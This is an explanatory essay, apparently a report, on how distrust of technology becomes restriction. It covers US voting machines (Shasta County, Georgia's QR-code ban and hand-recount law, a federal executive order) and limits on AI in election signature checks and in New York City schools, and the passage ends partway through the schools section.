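# Restricting AI because the public distrusts it: what voting technology shows

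## Trust, measured risk and how votes are counted by machine

Governments sometimes restrict a technology because people distrust it, even when tests have found little wrong with it. A restriction here means a legal ban, suspension or limit on an institution's use of the technology. Voting machines in the United States are the best-documented case. Similar limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are now proposed or in force in election offices, schools and government.

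On January 24, 2023, the Board of Supervisors in Shasta County, a rural and reliably Republican part of northern California, voted three to two to cancel its contract with Dominion Voting Systems. Dominion makes voting equipment and was the target of debunked theories about the 2020 presidential election. The supervisors did not look at any data first, according to Shasta Scout's *This Is About Restoring Trust*, and the switch would cost the county at least $1 million. Patrick Jones, the supervisor who brought the proposal, told the registrar of voters, Cathy Darling Allen, that most residents had no faith in the machines and that it was her job to restore it. He said that whether fraud had happened in Shasta was "not the point". Darling Allen answered that no state tests voting systems more rigorously than California, and she doubted that the board was hearing from the whole community.

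The board went on to pursue a hand count of every ballot, which the registrar estimated would need about 1,300 workers, according to Shasta County's *Board of Supervisors Moves Forward With Pursuit of Fully Manual Ballot Counting*. The state legislature then banned most hand counts, and the county bought replacement machines. In June 2026 Shasta's voters approved Measure B, a local initiative to require hand counts and photo identification and to end nearly all voting by mail. That November, California's Secretary of State announced that a court had struck the measure down for violating state law (Weber 2026, *Court Permanently Halts Implementation of Shasta's Unlawful Measure B*).

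What should a government do when public distrust of a technology doesn't match its measured risk? Measured risk is the likelihood and size of harm estimated from tests, audits, error rates or incident records. Voters can be wrong about a machine, testers can miss a fault, and politicians can be wrong about what voters think.

### Trust, distrust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted. Trusting someone means accepting some vulnerability to them and relying on their competence and willingness to do the job. Whether a system deserves trust does not depend on what people believe about it. *Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022) divides the trustworthiness of public institutions into competency (delivering consistently), integrity (honesty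 and transparency) and impartiality (avoiding conflicts of interest).

Distrust is an active expectation that a system, or the people running it, will fail or deceive, not just a lack of trust. D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, treats trust and distrust as contraries, meaning that nobody can hold both about the same matter, but a person can hold neither and wait to see. Someone who has never thought about tabulators, the machines that read and count marked ballots, neither trusts nor distrusts them.

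Why people distrust something matters as much as how strongly they distrust it. D'Cruz argues that doubt about a person's competence can stay within one area, though it tends to spread, while doubt about their good will spreads much further. Machines complicate this because they have no will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner but doesn't betray them. So a voter who distrusts a tabulator may think that it misreads ballots, or that the people who program it cheat. An accuracy test answers the first worry but does much less for the second, since anyone who suspects the officials has the same reason to suspect their test. Jones had the second kind of worry. He feared interference from outside the county, and was more concerned about national elections than about Shasta's own.

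Distrust can also be reasonable but mistaken. Philosophers call trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when its object is trustworthy, and the same distinction applies to distrust. A voter who reads a sound report of a security flaw has a reason to distrust a voting machine even if it counts every ballot correctly. A trust deficit is the amount by which distrust exceeds what the measured risk warrants, so identifying one depends on measuring the risk well.

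Norris (2022), in *In Praise of Skepticism*, builds a four-fold typology by crossing trust with trustworthiness. For voting machines the combinations look like this:

| | The system deserves trust | The system does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | Voters accept a tabulator whose totals match a hand count | Voters accept a machine without paper records that silently drops votes |
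| People distrust it | Voters reject a tabulator whose totals match a hand count | Voters reject a tabulator that an insider has reprogrammed |

Norris calls the two kinds of error credulous trust and cynical mistrust. Real cases are hard to place in the table because nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, and the parties to a dispute usually disagree about which column applies. Opinion polls do not settle that disagreement. The philosopher O'Neill objects that surveys of general attitudes do little to help someone trying to place trust well, because they don't measure whether the attitudes have any basis.

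Public judgment does carry some information, though. Norris compared surveys from about 80 societies with expert ratings of their governments and found that trust rose with the quality of government in open societies, but not in closed ones, where the state controls the news. These are correlations between whole countries, so they don't show whether voters in a particular county are right about a particular voting machine.

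### Two ballots on their way to the count

At some polling places, voters use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen that prints their choices on paper. Before the election, staff use central software, called the election management system, to prepare a file of contests and candidates and load it onto the device. The voter touches names on the screen, and the printed sheet lists them in readable text. In some configurations, it also repeats them in a QR code or other barcode. The voter can check the text but cannot read the code. Georgia's legislature outlawed counting votes from such codes. *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* (Groves, 2026) reports that it then voted to put off a decision on the voting system.

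The voter feeds the sheet into a tabulator, which reads either the code or marks at set positions on the page, depending on the system, and adds the votes to a running total. The paper drops into a box. After the polls close, staff combine the totals from all the tabulators, and officials later check them against the paper. Shasta Scout's *Shasta County conducts 1% manual tally* describes California's procedure, in which staff hand count a randomly chosen 1% and compare the result with the machine count for the same ballots. Some states use a risk-limiting audit, a hand check of randomly chosen ballots. If the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has a known minimum chance of correcting it.

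Software helps lay out ballots, print them, read them and total the votes. Ordinary programming can handle all of this, using rules that people write, such as counting a mark as a vote if it fills enough of an oval. Machine learning, in which software derives its rule from examples, could be used to interpret ambiguous marks. A March 2024 recall election in Shasta County produced one such mark. Staff hand counted most of the more than 9,300 ballots and found one discrepancy with the machines, according to Beam's *California supervisor who tried to get rid of Shasta County vote-counting machines*. The machine had skipped a ballot that a voter had not completely filled in, and staff decided that it counted.

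A mail ballot must also pass signature verification before it is tabulated. The voter seals the ballot in an envelope and signs the outside. People, software or both then compare that signature with those on file. If the signatures match, staff separate the ballot from the envelope to keep the vote secret, then send the ballot to be tabulated. If they do not match, the voter may get a chance to fix the problem. Sacramento County's *Counting Voting Ballots* (2025) explains that in California this involves a signature verification statement, which election staff process during the canvass, the official accounting after Election Day.

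Machine learning is better suited to checking signatures than to tabulating votes, because no programmer can write down exactly how much a person's signature may change over ten years. The software typically gives each pair of signatures a similarity score, and the election office picks a cut-off. A stricter cut-off lets fewer forgeries through but turns away more genuine voters.

If a tabulator misreads a ballot, a hand count can expose the mistake because the paper is still in the box. A hand count cannot expose the mistakes of signature software, because a wrongly rejected ballot never reaches the box and a wrongly accepted one looks like all the others. To check the software, an election office has to re-examine a sample of both accepted and rejected envelopes.

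### What goes into a measured risk

The simplest way to judge a voting machine is by its error rate, which staff estimate by hand counting ballots the machine has already counted. After California's statewide special election in November 2025, teams of four in San Luis Obispo County hand counted 1,219 ballots from three precincts and five batches of mail ballots, and every total matched the machine's. Shasta County's single discrepancy in 2024 came from an incomplete mark and amounted to fewer than one ballot in 4,600.

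Error rates describe machines that nobody is attacking. The evidence about attacks consists of known weaknesses that an intruder could use and signs that someone has used them. In 2022 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*, an advisory about flaws in a ballot-marking device. CISA explained in a bulletin that to exploit them, an attacker would need physical access to the device, access to the election management system, or a way to alter files before staff load them. One possible attack would make a ballot's barcode disagree with its readable text. In the advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, CISA calls checks on the ballots especially important against this attack. CISA reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in any election.

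Many complaints involve no attacker. On November 3, 2026, a problem with the barcodes on paper ballots delayed voting across Westchester County, New York (O'Bier, 2026, *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County*). Two weeks earlier, Stella Parton, the sister of the singer Dolly Parton, had said that a touchscreen in Nashville recorded her choice wrongly three times. Tennessee officials concluded that she had most likely pressed the wrong part of the screen, and they found no evidence of deliberate vote switching (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Dolly Parton’s sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*). Both Democrats and Republicans have made such complaints for years. A count of incidents means little unless it separates misprints, voter mistakes and tampering.

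The error rate is again the first thing to measure for an AI tool, but an average can hide differences between groups. Suppose that signature software checks 100,000 genuine envelopes. It wrongly flags 1% of 90,000 of them. The other 10,000 come from voters whose handwriting has changed with age or illness, and it wrongly flags 5% of those. In all, it flags 1,400 envelopes, or 1.4%, which an office might well accept, yet voters in the smaller group face five times the risk of the rest. To measure this, testers need error rates for each group, based on signatures like those the office will receive. Incident records can add failures that testers did not foresee, but only if somebody notices them, and voters who never learn that their envelopes were rejected won't complain.

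This is why finding no evidence of harm doesn't establish that no harm occurred. How much CISA's statement about exploitation should reassure anyone depends on how hard investigators looked and whether an attack would have left traces. A hand count can provide better evidence because a clean result limits how high the error rate is likely to be. If tabulators misread one ballot in 100, a random sample of 1,219 would almost certainly include a misread one. If they misread one in 1,000, the sample would miss the problem about 30% of the time, and at one in 10,000, nearly nine times in ten. San Luis Obispo's result is therefore strong evidence against frequent errors but weak evidence against rare ones. It is weaker still against a fault confined to one machine, because staff drew whole precincts and batches, and matching totals could in principle conceal mistakes that cancel out.

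Whether rare errors can change an outcome depends on the margin. The Shasta recall failed by 50 votes. An error rate of one in 1,000 would have affected about nine ballots there, too few to change the outcome, whereas one in 100 would have affected 93.

### What confidence surveys ask

Most evidence about the public comes from surveys. Voter confidence is the share of respondents who say officials have counted, or will count, votes accurately. Researchers usually ask how confident respondents are that votes were counted as the voters intended, which is a narrower question than whether the election was fair.

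Survey answers depend heavily on whose votes the question is about. Before the 2020 election, 38% of respondents in a national study were very confident about their own vote, according to the MIT Election Data and Science Lab. The figure was 35% for votes in their county, 29% for their state and 15% for the nation. Answers also depend on the wording of the question. Just before the 2016 election, 69% told the polling firm Gallup that they were very or somewhat confident in the accuracy of the national vote, while 30% expressed confidence in the "honesty of elections". The Lab warns that an advocate can find a figure to support almost any argument.

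People know about their own vote first-hand, but they learn about the national count from news reports and politicians. Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues note in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* that in six election cycles between 2008 and 2022, 97% to 99% of in-person voters reported no problem with their registration or with the voting equipment. They conclude that the few bad experiences at polling places cannot explain the scale of distrust, so making voting go more smoothly would probably raise trust only a little. Confidence also depends on party, rising among supporters of the winning side and falling among supporters of the losing side, a pattern known as the winner effect.

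A low score is also not the same as distrust. Respondents in the 2020 study could answer "don't know", but "not too confident" still covers both people who expect cheating and people who merely have doubts. High scores can mislead too. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016, Republicans expressed considerable trust in the election, yet they were 30 percentage points less likely than Democrats to say that foreign countries had tried to influence it. US intelligence agencies agreed that foreign countries had tried to do so.

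Election results are no clearer a measure of public trust. In June 2026, Shasta's voters backed Measure B and its hand counts. On the same day, they appeared to vote out Clint Curtis, the registrar who had promoted the measure and a public skeptic of voting machines. CalMatters (2026) reported that in early returns about 56% had voted for his opponent, Joanna Francescut, who had helped run the 2024 count that showed the machines were off by one ballot.

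## How distrust of voting machines became law in the United States

Today's laws on American voting machines go back to the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes out of almost six million. Many counties used punch cards, and people voted by pushing out a small square of paper called a chad. If the chad stayed partly attached, the card reader could miss the vote. Officials spent weeks holding cards up to the light to work out what voters had meant, until the Supreme Court stopped the recount.

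Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA), which both chambers passed by wide bipartisan margins. HAVA gave states money to replace punch cards and lever machines, and it required every polling place to have at least one machine that voters with disabilities could use on their own. It also created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a bipartisan federal agency that writes guidelines for voting equipment and certifies machines against them. In this case, the measured risk supported the public's distrust. A joint Caltech and MIT project had estimated in 2001 that faulty equipment and confusing ballots lost 1.5 to 2 million votes nationwide. Election officials wanted the money, disability organizations wanted the accessible machines, and few people defended punch cards.

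### The campaign for paper records

Many counties spent their HAVA money on touchscreens that kept votes only in computer memory. The act required a paper record for audits but did not require that voters see it, so a machine could comply by printing its stored votes after the polls closed. Computer scientists objected that this record was worthless as a check. If the software stored a vote for someone other than the candidate shown on the screen, the voter would not notice, and a recount would print the same wrong vote.

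David Dill, a computer scientist at Stanford, began collecting signatures against paperless machines in 2003 and later founded Verified Voting, a nonprofit that campaigns for paper ballots. In July 2003, Tadayoshi Kohno and three colleagues published an analysis of touchscreen source code that the manufacturer, Diebold, had left on an open internet site. They found that a voter with a homemade smart card could cast many ballots. Diebold disputed their conclusions. Nobody had shown that anyone had stolen a vote this way, but the machines kept no independent record that would reveal such a theft.

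State legislatures acted first. Nevada had printers on its touchscreen voting machines in time for the 2004 election, and California's legislature voted the same year to require paper records. Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey proposed a national requirement, but his bill never became law.

Florida passed its own paper ballot law after another disputed count. In 2006, touchscreens in Sarasota County recorded no choice in a congressional race on about 18,000 ballots, and the winner's margin was 369 votes. State auditors found no malfunction, and the most likely explanation is that a confusing screen layout led voters to skip the contest. But without paper ballots, nobody could settle the matter with a recount. The next year, Florida's legislature replaced most of the state's touchscreens with paper ballots. It had no proof that a machine had miscounted, but it didn't need proof to act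 on the documented weakness that a miscount would have left no trace.

Georgia bought paperless touchscreens for the whole state in 2002. In 2019, during a lawsuit over their security, the legislature ordered that ballot-marking devices replace them. Several computer security researchers urged the state to use hand-marked ballots instead, partly because voters cannot read the QR codes that the devices print. They raised this technical objection before the 2020 election, so it did not arise from the claims that followed.

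### After 2020

Georgia first used the new machines statewide in its 2020 primary. That November, Donald Trump narrowly lost the state, and he and his supporters claimed without evidence that the machines had deleted or switched votes (ABC News, *Georgia's vote-counting method will soon be banned*, 2026). Election staff then counted all of the roughly five million presidential ballots by hand and confirmed Joe Biden's win. They read the printed text, not the codes, so the count would have revealed a mismatch large enough to change the outcome.

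The claims still spread well beyond Georgia. Cassidy and Ramer (2022) reported in *Some in GOP want ballots to be counted by hand, not machines* that by March 2022, Republican lawmakers in at least six states had introduced bills to replace tabulators with hand counts of every ballot. The states were Arizona, Colorado, Missouri, New Hampshire, Washington and West Virginia.

The sponsors gave different reasons. Mark Alliegro of New Hampshire said he was motivated by his own analysis of recounts in nearly 50 state legislative races, not by the presidential election, though some of his bill's supporters believed that Trump had really won in a landslide. Recounts are the right kind of evidence, but the first academic research on the question also used New Hampshire recounts, and it found the machines more accurate than people. Mitch Boggs Jr. of Missouri made no technical case, saying he had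 no proof of manipulation and was responding to his constituents: "You file what the constituents are asking for." Patrick Jones took a similar position in Shasta County a year later. Boggs added that his own constituents really wanted transparency, which a legislature can provide without banning anything.

Most of these early bills failed. West Virginia's died in committee. A New Hampshire House committee voted unanimously against Alliegro's, and nine towns in the state rejected the idea in local votes the same week. Some of the opponents were Republicans who had run elections. Peggy McGaugh, a Missouri representative and former county clerk, had seen enough errors in hand tallies in the 1990s to switch her county to machines. California's legislature banned most hand counts after Shasta's supervisors tried to adopt one. Proposals have continued, however. A 2026 amendment in the Wyoming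 Legislature would require officials to count all ballots by hand, after checking in public that the seals on the ballot containers were intact.

### The federal order on barcodes

A ban on barcodes is much narrower than a ban on tabulators. According to Verified Voting, some ballot-marking devices print no code, only plain text or a sheet that looks like a hand-marked ballot. A state can therefore stop using the codes and keep touchscreens, tabulators or both.

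On March 25, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14248 on elections, whose stated aim was "to protect election integrity". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14248* (2025), one clause directed the EAC to amend its guidelines so that voting systems would not count votes from barcodes or QR codes, except where voters with disabilities needed them. Another clause gave the agency 180 days to review voting systems under the new standards and withdraw every certification it had granted under older ones.

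The EAC's guidelines are voluntary under federal law. But many states require new equipment to meet them, which makes them binding in much of the country, as the election news outlet Votebeat (2025) pointed out. By September 2025 the EAC had certified only one system to the latest version of the guidelines, adopted in 2021. Withdrawing all the older certifications would have left most American voters using uncertified machines, and the Brennan Center argued in a court brief that many states would have had no equipment they could legally use.

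The barcode clause was supported by real evidence in CISA's 2022 advisory, which described flaws that could make a ballot's code and text disagree. But the request came from a president who had singled out these machines for years based on a false story. The EAC's chairman, Donald Palmer, told Votebeat only that the executive branch had expressed security concerns.

The EAC's response was mild. In May 2025 its commissioners endorsed paper records for every vote, which nearly all systems already produced. In July its staff proposed new wording on barcodes but said the existing guidelines already contained the ban, because any electronic device that can print barcodes must meet accessibility rules. That reasoning would seem to exempt every machine the ban was meant to cover, since the ban has an exception for voters with disabilities. The agency's technical committee postponed its vote.

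Washington and Oregon sued, and in January 2026 Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled both clauses unlawful. The Constitution gives the president no authority over how states and Congress run federal elections, he wrote, so the power would have to come from a statute. In HAVA, Congress gave the job to the EAC and laid down the steps:

1. The EAC takes public comment and considers its technical committee's recommendations.
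2. Two further boards review the proposal.
3. After at least 90 days, the commissioners vote, and three of the four must agree.

Trump's order fixed the result before any of this had happened. The government argued that the president may direct executive agencies and that he had only told the EAC to start the process. Chun answered that the order dictated what the amended guidelines had to contain. He struck down the new standards and found that the president could not make the EAC recertify machines under them either. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Strikes Citizenship Proof for Mail-In Voter Registration* reports that he barred the EAC from carrying out the clauses anywhere, not just in the two states that sued.

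Chun ruled on who may change the guidelines, not on whether barcodes are safe, so the EAC could still ban them through its ordinary process. His opinion includes testimony from local election officials that withdrawing certification would damage voters' confidence in machines that still counted accurately. These officials had an interest in keeping their equipment, and they were only predicting the effect.

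### Georgia bans its own counting method

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 189* (2024), which Governor Brian Kemp signed that May, makes the readable text on a printed ballot the official vote for every count, recount and audit. Tabulators may read that text, or a mark that clearly shows the voter's choice, but not "a QR code, bar code, or similar coding". The ban was to start on July 1, 2026. All 19 sponsors were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *GA SB189* (2024).

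Two groups had asked for this, for different reasons. Trump's supporters held that the machines had switched votes in 2020. Election security advocates, many of whom accepted the 2020 result, said that hackers could get into the machines and that voters could not check a code they could not read. The 2022 federal advisory covered the ImageCast X, the device Georgia uses. State officials replied that nobody could exploit the device's flaws in a real election.

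The clause addresses the documented weakness fairly well. If an attacker changes the printed code but not the text, a tabulator that reads the text will still count what the voter saw. The clause does not protect against an attacker who changes both, unless the voter reads the printout and notices. This is one reason security advocates prefer ballots marked by hand.

The ban can do much less about the false story. People had already counted the readable text in the 2020 election, and no rule about future ballots can add to that evidence. Anyone who believes that officials rigged the software that reads codes can just as easily believe that they will rig the software that reads text. A legislator could have voted for the clause because of the security argument, the false story, or both, and the wording would be the same. The false claims about 2020 are therefore no reason to oppose the ban,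 and the security argument, though sound, does not support those claims.

The legislature's next actions may be better evidence of its priorities. The 2024 law gave counties neither money nor a clear plan, the ACLU of Georgia notes. In 2025 the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, told lawmakers that updating the equipment would cost about $66 million, but they repeatedly failed to provide the money, according to Georgia Recorder (2026). The state has also never paid for upgrades to fix the known security flaws, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. A legislature acting mainly on the technical findings would presumably have started with those upgrades. But legislatures often fail to fund projects they sincerely support, so the lack of funding is only weak evidence of motive.

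In Georgia's regular legislative session of 2026, the two Republican-led chambers disagreed about what should replace the codes. Senate Republicans backed a quick change to hand-marked ballots, which Trump and his supporters wanted, but local election officials warned against an overhaul so close to an election. The House passed a slower plan to buy a new system before the 2028 presidential election, which would read filled-in ovals or printed text. The session ended in April without an agreement (AlbanyCEO, *Georgia Elections Bill Fails*, 2026). The ban on the codes was due to take effect in less than three months, and the state had no other way of counting ballots.

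A special election for a seat in Congress, scheduled for July 28, made the problem urgent. Raffensperger's office told the six counties involved to count twice. Tabulators would read the QR codes for the election-night results. Then, before certification, character-recognition software would read the printed text from images of the same ballots, and its totals would be official. The Daily Signal reported that some officials believed the law barred the codes only from the final count, which was consistent with this plan. The State Election Board gave the counties conflicting guidance. Representative Victor Anderson, a Republican who chaired the House committee on elections, warned that without a new law, workers in Georgia's 159 counties would probably have to count millions of ballots by hand in November.

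### The special session of June 2026

Kemp called the legislature back on June 17. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 3EX* (2026) at first did little more than move the deadline to January 1, 2028, which both parties broadly supported. It also set up a committee to plan the next voting system and extended the state's risk-limiting audits to more contests. The dispute was over a recount clause that Senate Republicans added on the floor on June 20.

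| Version | Which contests | When people recount by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 3EX as introduced | None | The bill has no recount clause |
| Senate Bill 3EX as the Senate passed it on June 20 | The top two races on the ballot in every election, including primaries and runoffs | Always, whatever the margin, and before officials certify the result |
| SB 3EX as a House committee rewrote it on June 23 | General elections for eight state offices, from governor to labor commissioner, if the contest is first or second on the ballot | Only if the margin is 0.5% of the vote or less, and after certification |

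Max Burns, the Republican senator who wrote the bill, defended the Senate's version at a House hearing on June 22. He said the clause was meant to give Georgians confidence that officials had counted their votes accurately, and he argued that hand and machine counts could "coexist and confirm each other's ultimate results". He did not claim that people count better than machines. After the hearing, he said that he did not disagree with many of his opponents' arguments, according to WABE's *Proposal to hand recount Georgia ballots would lead to inaccurate, delayed elections* (2026).

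Noelle Kahaian, a Republican representative, offered better evidence. She pointed to a 2022 primary race for county commission in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, where a fault in the election system had led staff to recount every ballot by hand. The hand count moved the candidate who had apparently finished third into first place. The case strongly supports checking machines against paper when something looks wrong, but it is weaker support for recounting two races by hand in every election, because odd results had already revealed the fault in DeKalb.

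Democrats objected to the cost, the delay and the mistakes that thousands of tired counters would make. They also questioned what would happen when the two counts differed, since two counts of millions of ballots will almost never match exactly. The Senate's clause said that if the first count proved incorrect, officials must correct the returns "accordingly" before certification. Shea Roberts, a Democratic representative, asked according to what. Burns said that a count would be correct if it fell within a margin of error in state law, and that the hand count did not automatically take priority, but he did not explain how officials would correct the returns. Kim Jackson, the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, accused Republicans of deliberately building in a way to create doubt so that they could contest a Democratic victory in November.

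Nobody can verify Jackson's charge about intentions, but the worry about mismatches does not depend on it, and people with no partisan stake shared that worry. Joseph Kirk, who runs elections in Bartow County and leads the state association of election officials, said that when totals shift slightly, people ask why, and the usual answer is that the people counting made a mistake. Homan (2026) reports in *Ballot QR code bill headed to governor* that the association had supported the original bill but withdrew its support when the Senate added the recounts, and that Kirk welcomed the narrower version.

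The House committee rewrote the clause on the morning of June 23, and both chambers passed the bill that day. The House vote was 94 to 79, with one Democrat in favor and three Republicans against. The Senate vote was 36 to 16, with four Democrats in favor. Kemp signed it two days later, according to Ballotpedia's *Georgia enacts legislation extending voting machine deadline, establishing automatic hand recounts* (2026).

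The final clause changes much less than the Senate's would have. Billard and Emerson (2026) explain for Verified Voting that candidates in Georgia could already ask for a recount when the margin was 0.5% or less, and that counties usually did it by machine. For the eight offices, the recount is now automatic, people do it by hand, and their totals become the official result. The state pays counties that finish within 17 days. Federal races are exempt, although the claims about 2020 concerned a presidential race. Of the top two contests in November 2026, for U.S. Senate and governor, only the governor's race could have triggered a hand recount.

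Few people got what they wanted from the law. Garland Favorito, a founder of the activist group VoterGA and a leading advocate of hand-marked, hand-counted ballots, called it "a mixed bag" that would not make the 2026 elections secure. Representative Jasmine Clark, a Democrat, accused Republicans of catering to people who would never accept an election they had lost. Harold Jones II, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said a few of his members had voted yes because the alternative was chaos after July 1. In his view, some Georgians lacked confidence mainly because Republican politicians would not call groundless theories untrue, and the bill would have no effect if that continued.

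Lawmakers also limited the role of an official they distrusted, Secretary of State Raffensperger. In January 2021 Raffensperger, a Republican, refused Trump's request to "find" enough votes to reverse the result in Georgia. The 2024 act removed the secretary of state from the State Election Board, where he had been a nonvoting member. The 2026 act bars the current secretary from choosing the next voting system and voids anything he does toward it, though the new committee may ask his staff for advice. Legislative leaders and the governor, all Republicans, appoint the committee's nine members, and Democrats failed to get a guaranteed seat. Anderson said he trusted the House speaker to appoint members of both parties.

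The House instructed the committee to recommend a system of hand-marked ballots, printed on demand at the polling place. That would bring Georgia close to what security researchers advised in 2019. The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027. That leaves the state eleven months to find the money, choose a supplier, deliver the equipment and train the staff before the QR codes become illegal again. Burns said "you'd always want more time" when asked whether that was long enough (Groves, 2026, *Georgia Republicans move to keep touchscreen voting to head off election mess*).

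## Limits on AI in election offices, schools and government

Unlike Georgia's legislators, who restricted machines that counties had used for years, Arizona's tried to keep AI out of elections when few election offices used it. Senate Bill 1565, which Republican state senator Frank Carroll sponsored in 2023, would have banned AI and "learning software" from voting equipment, the processing of early ballots, signature checks on their envelopes, and electronic adjudication. In electronic adjudication, a board of people looks at the image of a ballot that the tabulator read as blank, or at a write-in name, and decides what the voter meant.

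The Senate passed the bill 16 to 13 and the House passed it 31 to 26, according to the Arizona Legislature's fact sheet *ballot processing; electronic adjudication; limitation*. Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 18, 2023. According to Senate staff's summary of her veto message, she objected that the bill tried to solve challenges that Arizona did not currently face. Carroll and five other Republicans sponsored nearly the same text in 2024 as SB 1360. The Senate again passed it 16 to 13, but it died in the House after a second reading on February 27, according to LegiScan's *AZ SB1360* (2024).

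### Signature software in Maricopa County

Hobbs's reason was only partly right. Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix and most of the state's voters, had added a program called Verus Pro to its signature checks in June 2020. It gave each signature a confidence score from 0 to 100 and sorted the envelopes into a high-confidence and a low-confidence batch. Wright (2022), an assistant to the state's attorney general, Mark Brnovich, called this AI in *Response to Maricopa County Recorder Stephen Richer's Emails* and objected that the county had introduced it without the secretary of state's approval or any public discussion.

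The county replied that people verified every signature. Its lawyer wrote that staff learned to ignore the labels and treat both batches alike, according to a local news report, YourValley's *AG*. Wright answered that internal emails showed the county had trained staff to analyze the two batches differently. Brnovich had political reasons to press the point, since he was running for the U.S. Senate under pressure from Trump's supporters. He told the podcaster Steve Bannon that the county had admitted using AI to verify signatures, which was more than its lawyer had said.

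The dispute was about whether labels sway the staff who see them, which the county could have measured. If staff who can't see the labels make the same decisions about a sample of envelopes as staff who can, the labels do no harm. Maricopa audited 2% of the signatures it approved, but Wright complained that her office had never received the 2020 results.

The official summaries of SB 1565 don't mention Maricopa, so any link between this dispute and the bill is a guess. In April 2024, a year after the veto, Maricopa's Republican recorder, Stephen Richer, was advertising for a contractor to compare signatures using AI and machine learning. The Star News Network's *Controversial Maricopa County Elections Official Stephen Richer Wants to Use AI* (2024), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, quotes the advertisement.

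The bill also left open what counted as AI. The Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1565* lists no definition among the bill's provisions. As background, House staff cited a federal definition that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. Even an ordinary vote tabulator might fit that definition, since it decides which marks count as votes. Some legislators might have welcomed so broad a reading. At a hearing on other election bills, Sonny Borrelli, a Republican senator, talked about getting rid of "all these daggum electronic machines", according to News From The States' *Critics*.

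No state appears to have enacted a ban like Arizona's since. Voting Rights Lab's *2026 Legislative Session in Review* (2026) covers new state laws on voter identification, proof of citizenship and mail voting, and it mentions no ban on AI in election offices. States have instead passed laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. Maryland became the 30th state with such a law in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. These laws govern what people publish about an election and don't stop election offices from using AI in their own work.

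### What election offices do with AI

Election offices use AI mostly for work that doesn't involve handling ballots. The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026) found that 16% of local election officials used AI in their jobs, up from 5% in 2024. They used it most often to draft social media posts and create graphics. Nearly half, 46%, wanted government guidance on using it, and AI vendors had approached 19%. The Center received answers from 834 officials, fewer than one in ten of those it contacted. It weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, but officials with strong views on the survey's subjects may still have been more likely to respond.

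SB 1565 would probably not have affected the posts and graphics, since its specific clauses covered equipment, early ballots, signatures and adjudication. Election offices were using signature software before chatbots became popular. Nearly 30 counties in at least eight states were using it by the 2020 election, according to Marketplace's *Robots will be verifying some of our ballots. Can we trust them?*. Some of their officials may not think of it as AI when they answer a survey, so the 16% could be too low.

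There is reason to be wary of using AI to check signatures. Candidates in Arizona must collect signatures to get on the ballot, and their opponents now use AI to look for invalid ones. Software that challengers used in 2024 was faulty and led to the dismissal of lawsuits, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *Automated petition review* (2026). The FBI has considered using AI to examine signatures on ballot envelopes. Experts told ProPublica that general-purpose AI was unlikely to be accurate enough, and that any system's accuracy would depend on the number and quality of signatures available for comparison. These reports don't give an error rate for the specialized software that counties use.

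In the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Bringing AI to the Ballot Box*, Lia Merivaki of Georgetown University describes an office that uses AI to search its voter list for people with missing information, then writes to ask whether they are citizens. She says this violates federal law and could intimidate eligible voters, even though it sounds reasonable. She also expects voters to trust a chatbot less than they would an election official.

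### Banning a tool before anyone uses it

Banning a technology costs little before an institution relies on it. Georgia needed about $66 million to stop counting QR codes, whereas Arizona's legislative staff expected SB 1565 to cost the state's general fund nothing. An early ban also meets less opposition, because few vendors lose contracts and few clerks have to retrain. It can also prevent a dependence that would be hard to undo, since a county that has dismissed its signature reviewers can't easily replace them a week before an election.

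The main drawback of such limits is that an office barred from using a tool produces no records of how well the tool works. SB 1565 would also have repealed a clause that let the secretary of state, or a city or town, approve a voting system for experimental use. A county could still have run signature software on old envelopes and compared the results with its staff's earlier decisions. But a county has little reason to pay for such a trial when the law forbids it to act on a good result.

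A ban also shifts the burden of proof. Supporters of a tool must persuade a legislature that it is safe, whereas without a ban its critics would have to persuade officials that it is too risky. The ban also makes evidence of safety harder to collect. An expiry date or a required trial would have reduced this problem, but neither appears in the official summaries of SB 1565.

### School limits in New York and Los Angeles

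The two largest school districts in the United States did set an end date for their restrictions. On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI, which produces text or images in response to a prompt. The moratorium covers students through eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children or about two-thirds of enrollment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High school students may use AI in limited ways, such as in lessons about AI itself. Students with disabilities and English learners may keep using assistive technology, according to Gould's *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (2026). Teachers may still use approved tools to plan lessons and translate materials, but not to grade work, counsel students in crisis or write special education plans.

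The city's first draft policy, in March, was much looser and left most student uses to individual teachers. After a backlash, the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that it had "missed the mark", according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Parent groups campaigned for a moratorium, and 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for an immediate pause until the city had developed "rigorous guardrails", according to a news story on ArcaMax. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the teachers' union, said parents were upset because "all they hear are these horror stories about A.I." (Taitt, *No AI until high school*). But he also called AI "a very dangerous thing" and wanted schools to vet products before using them.

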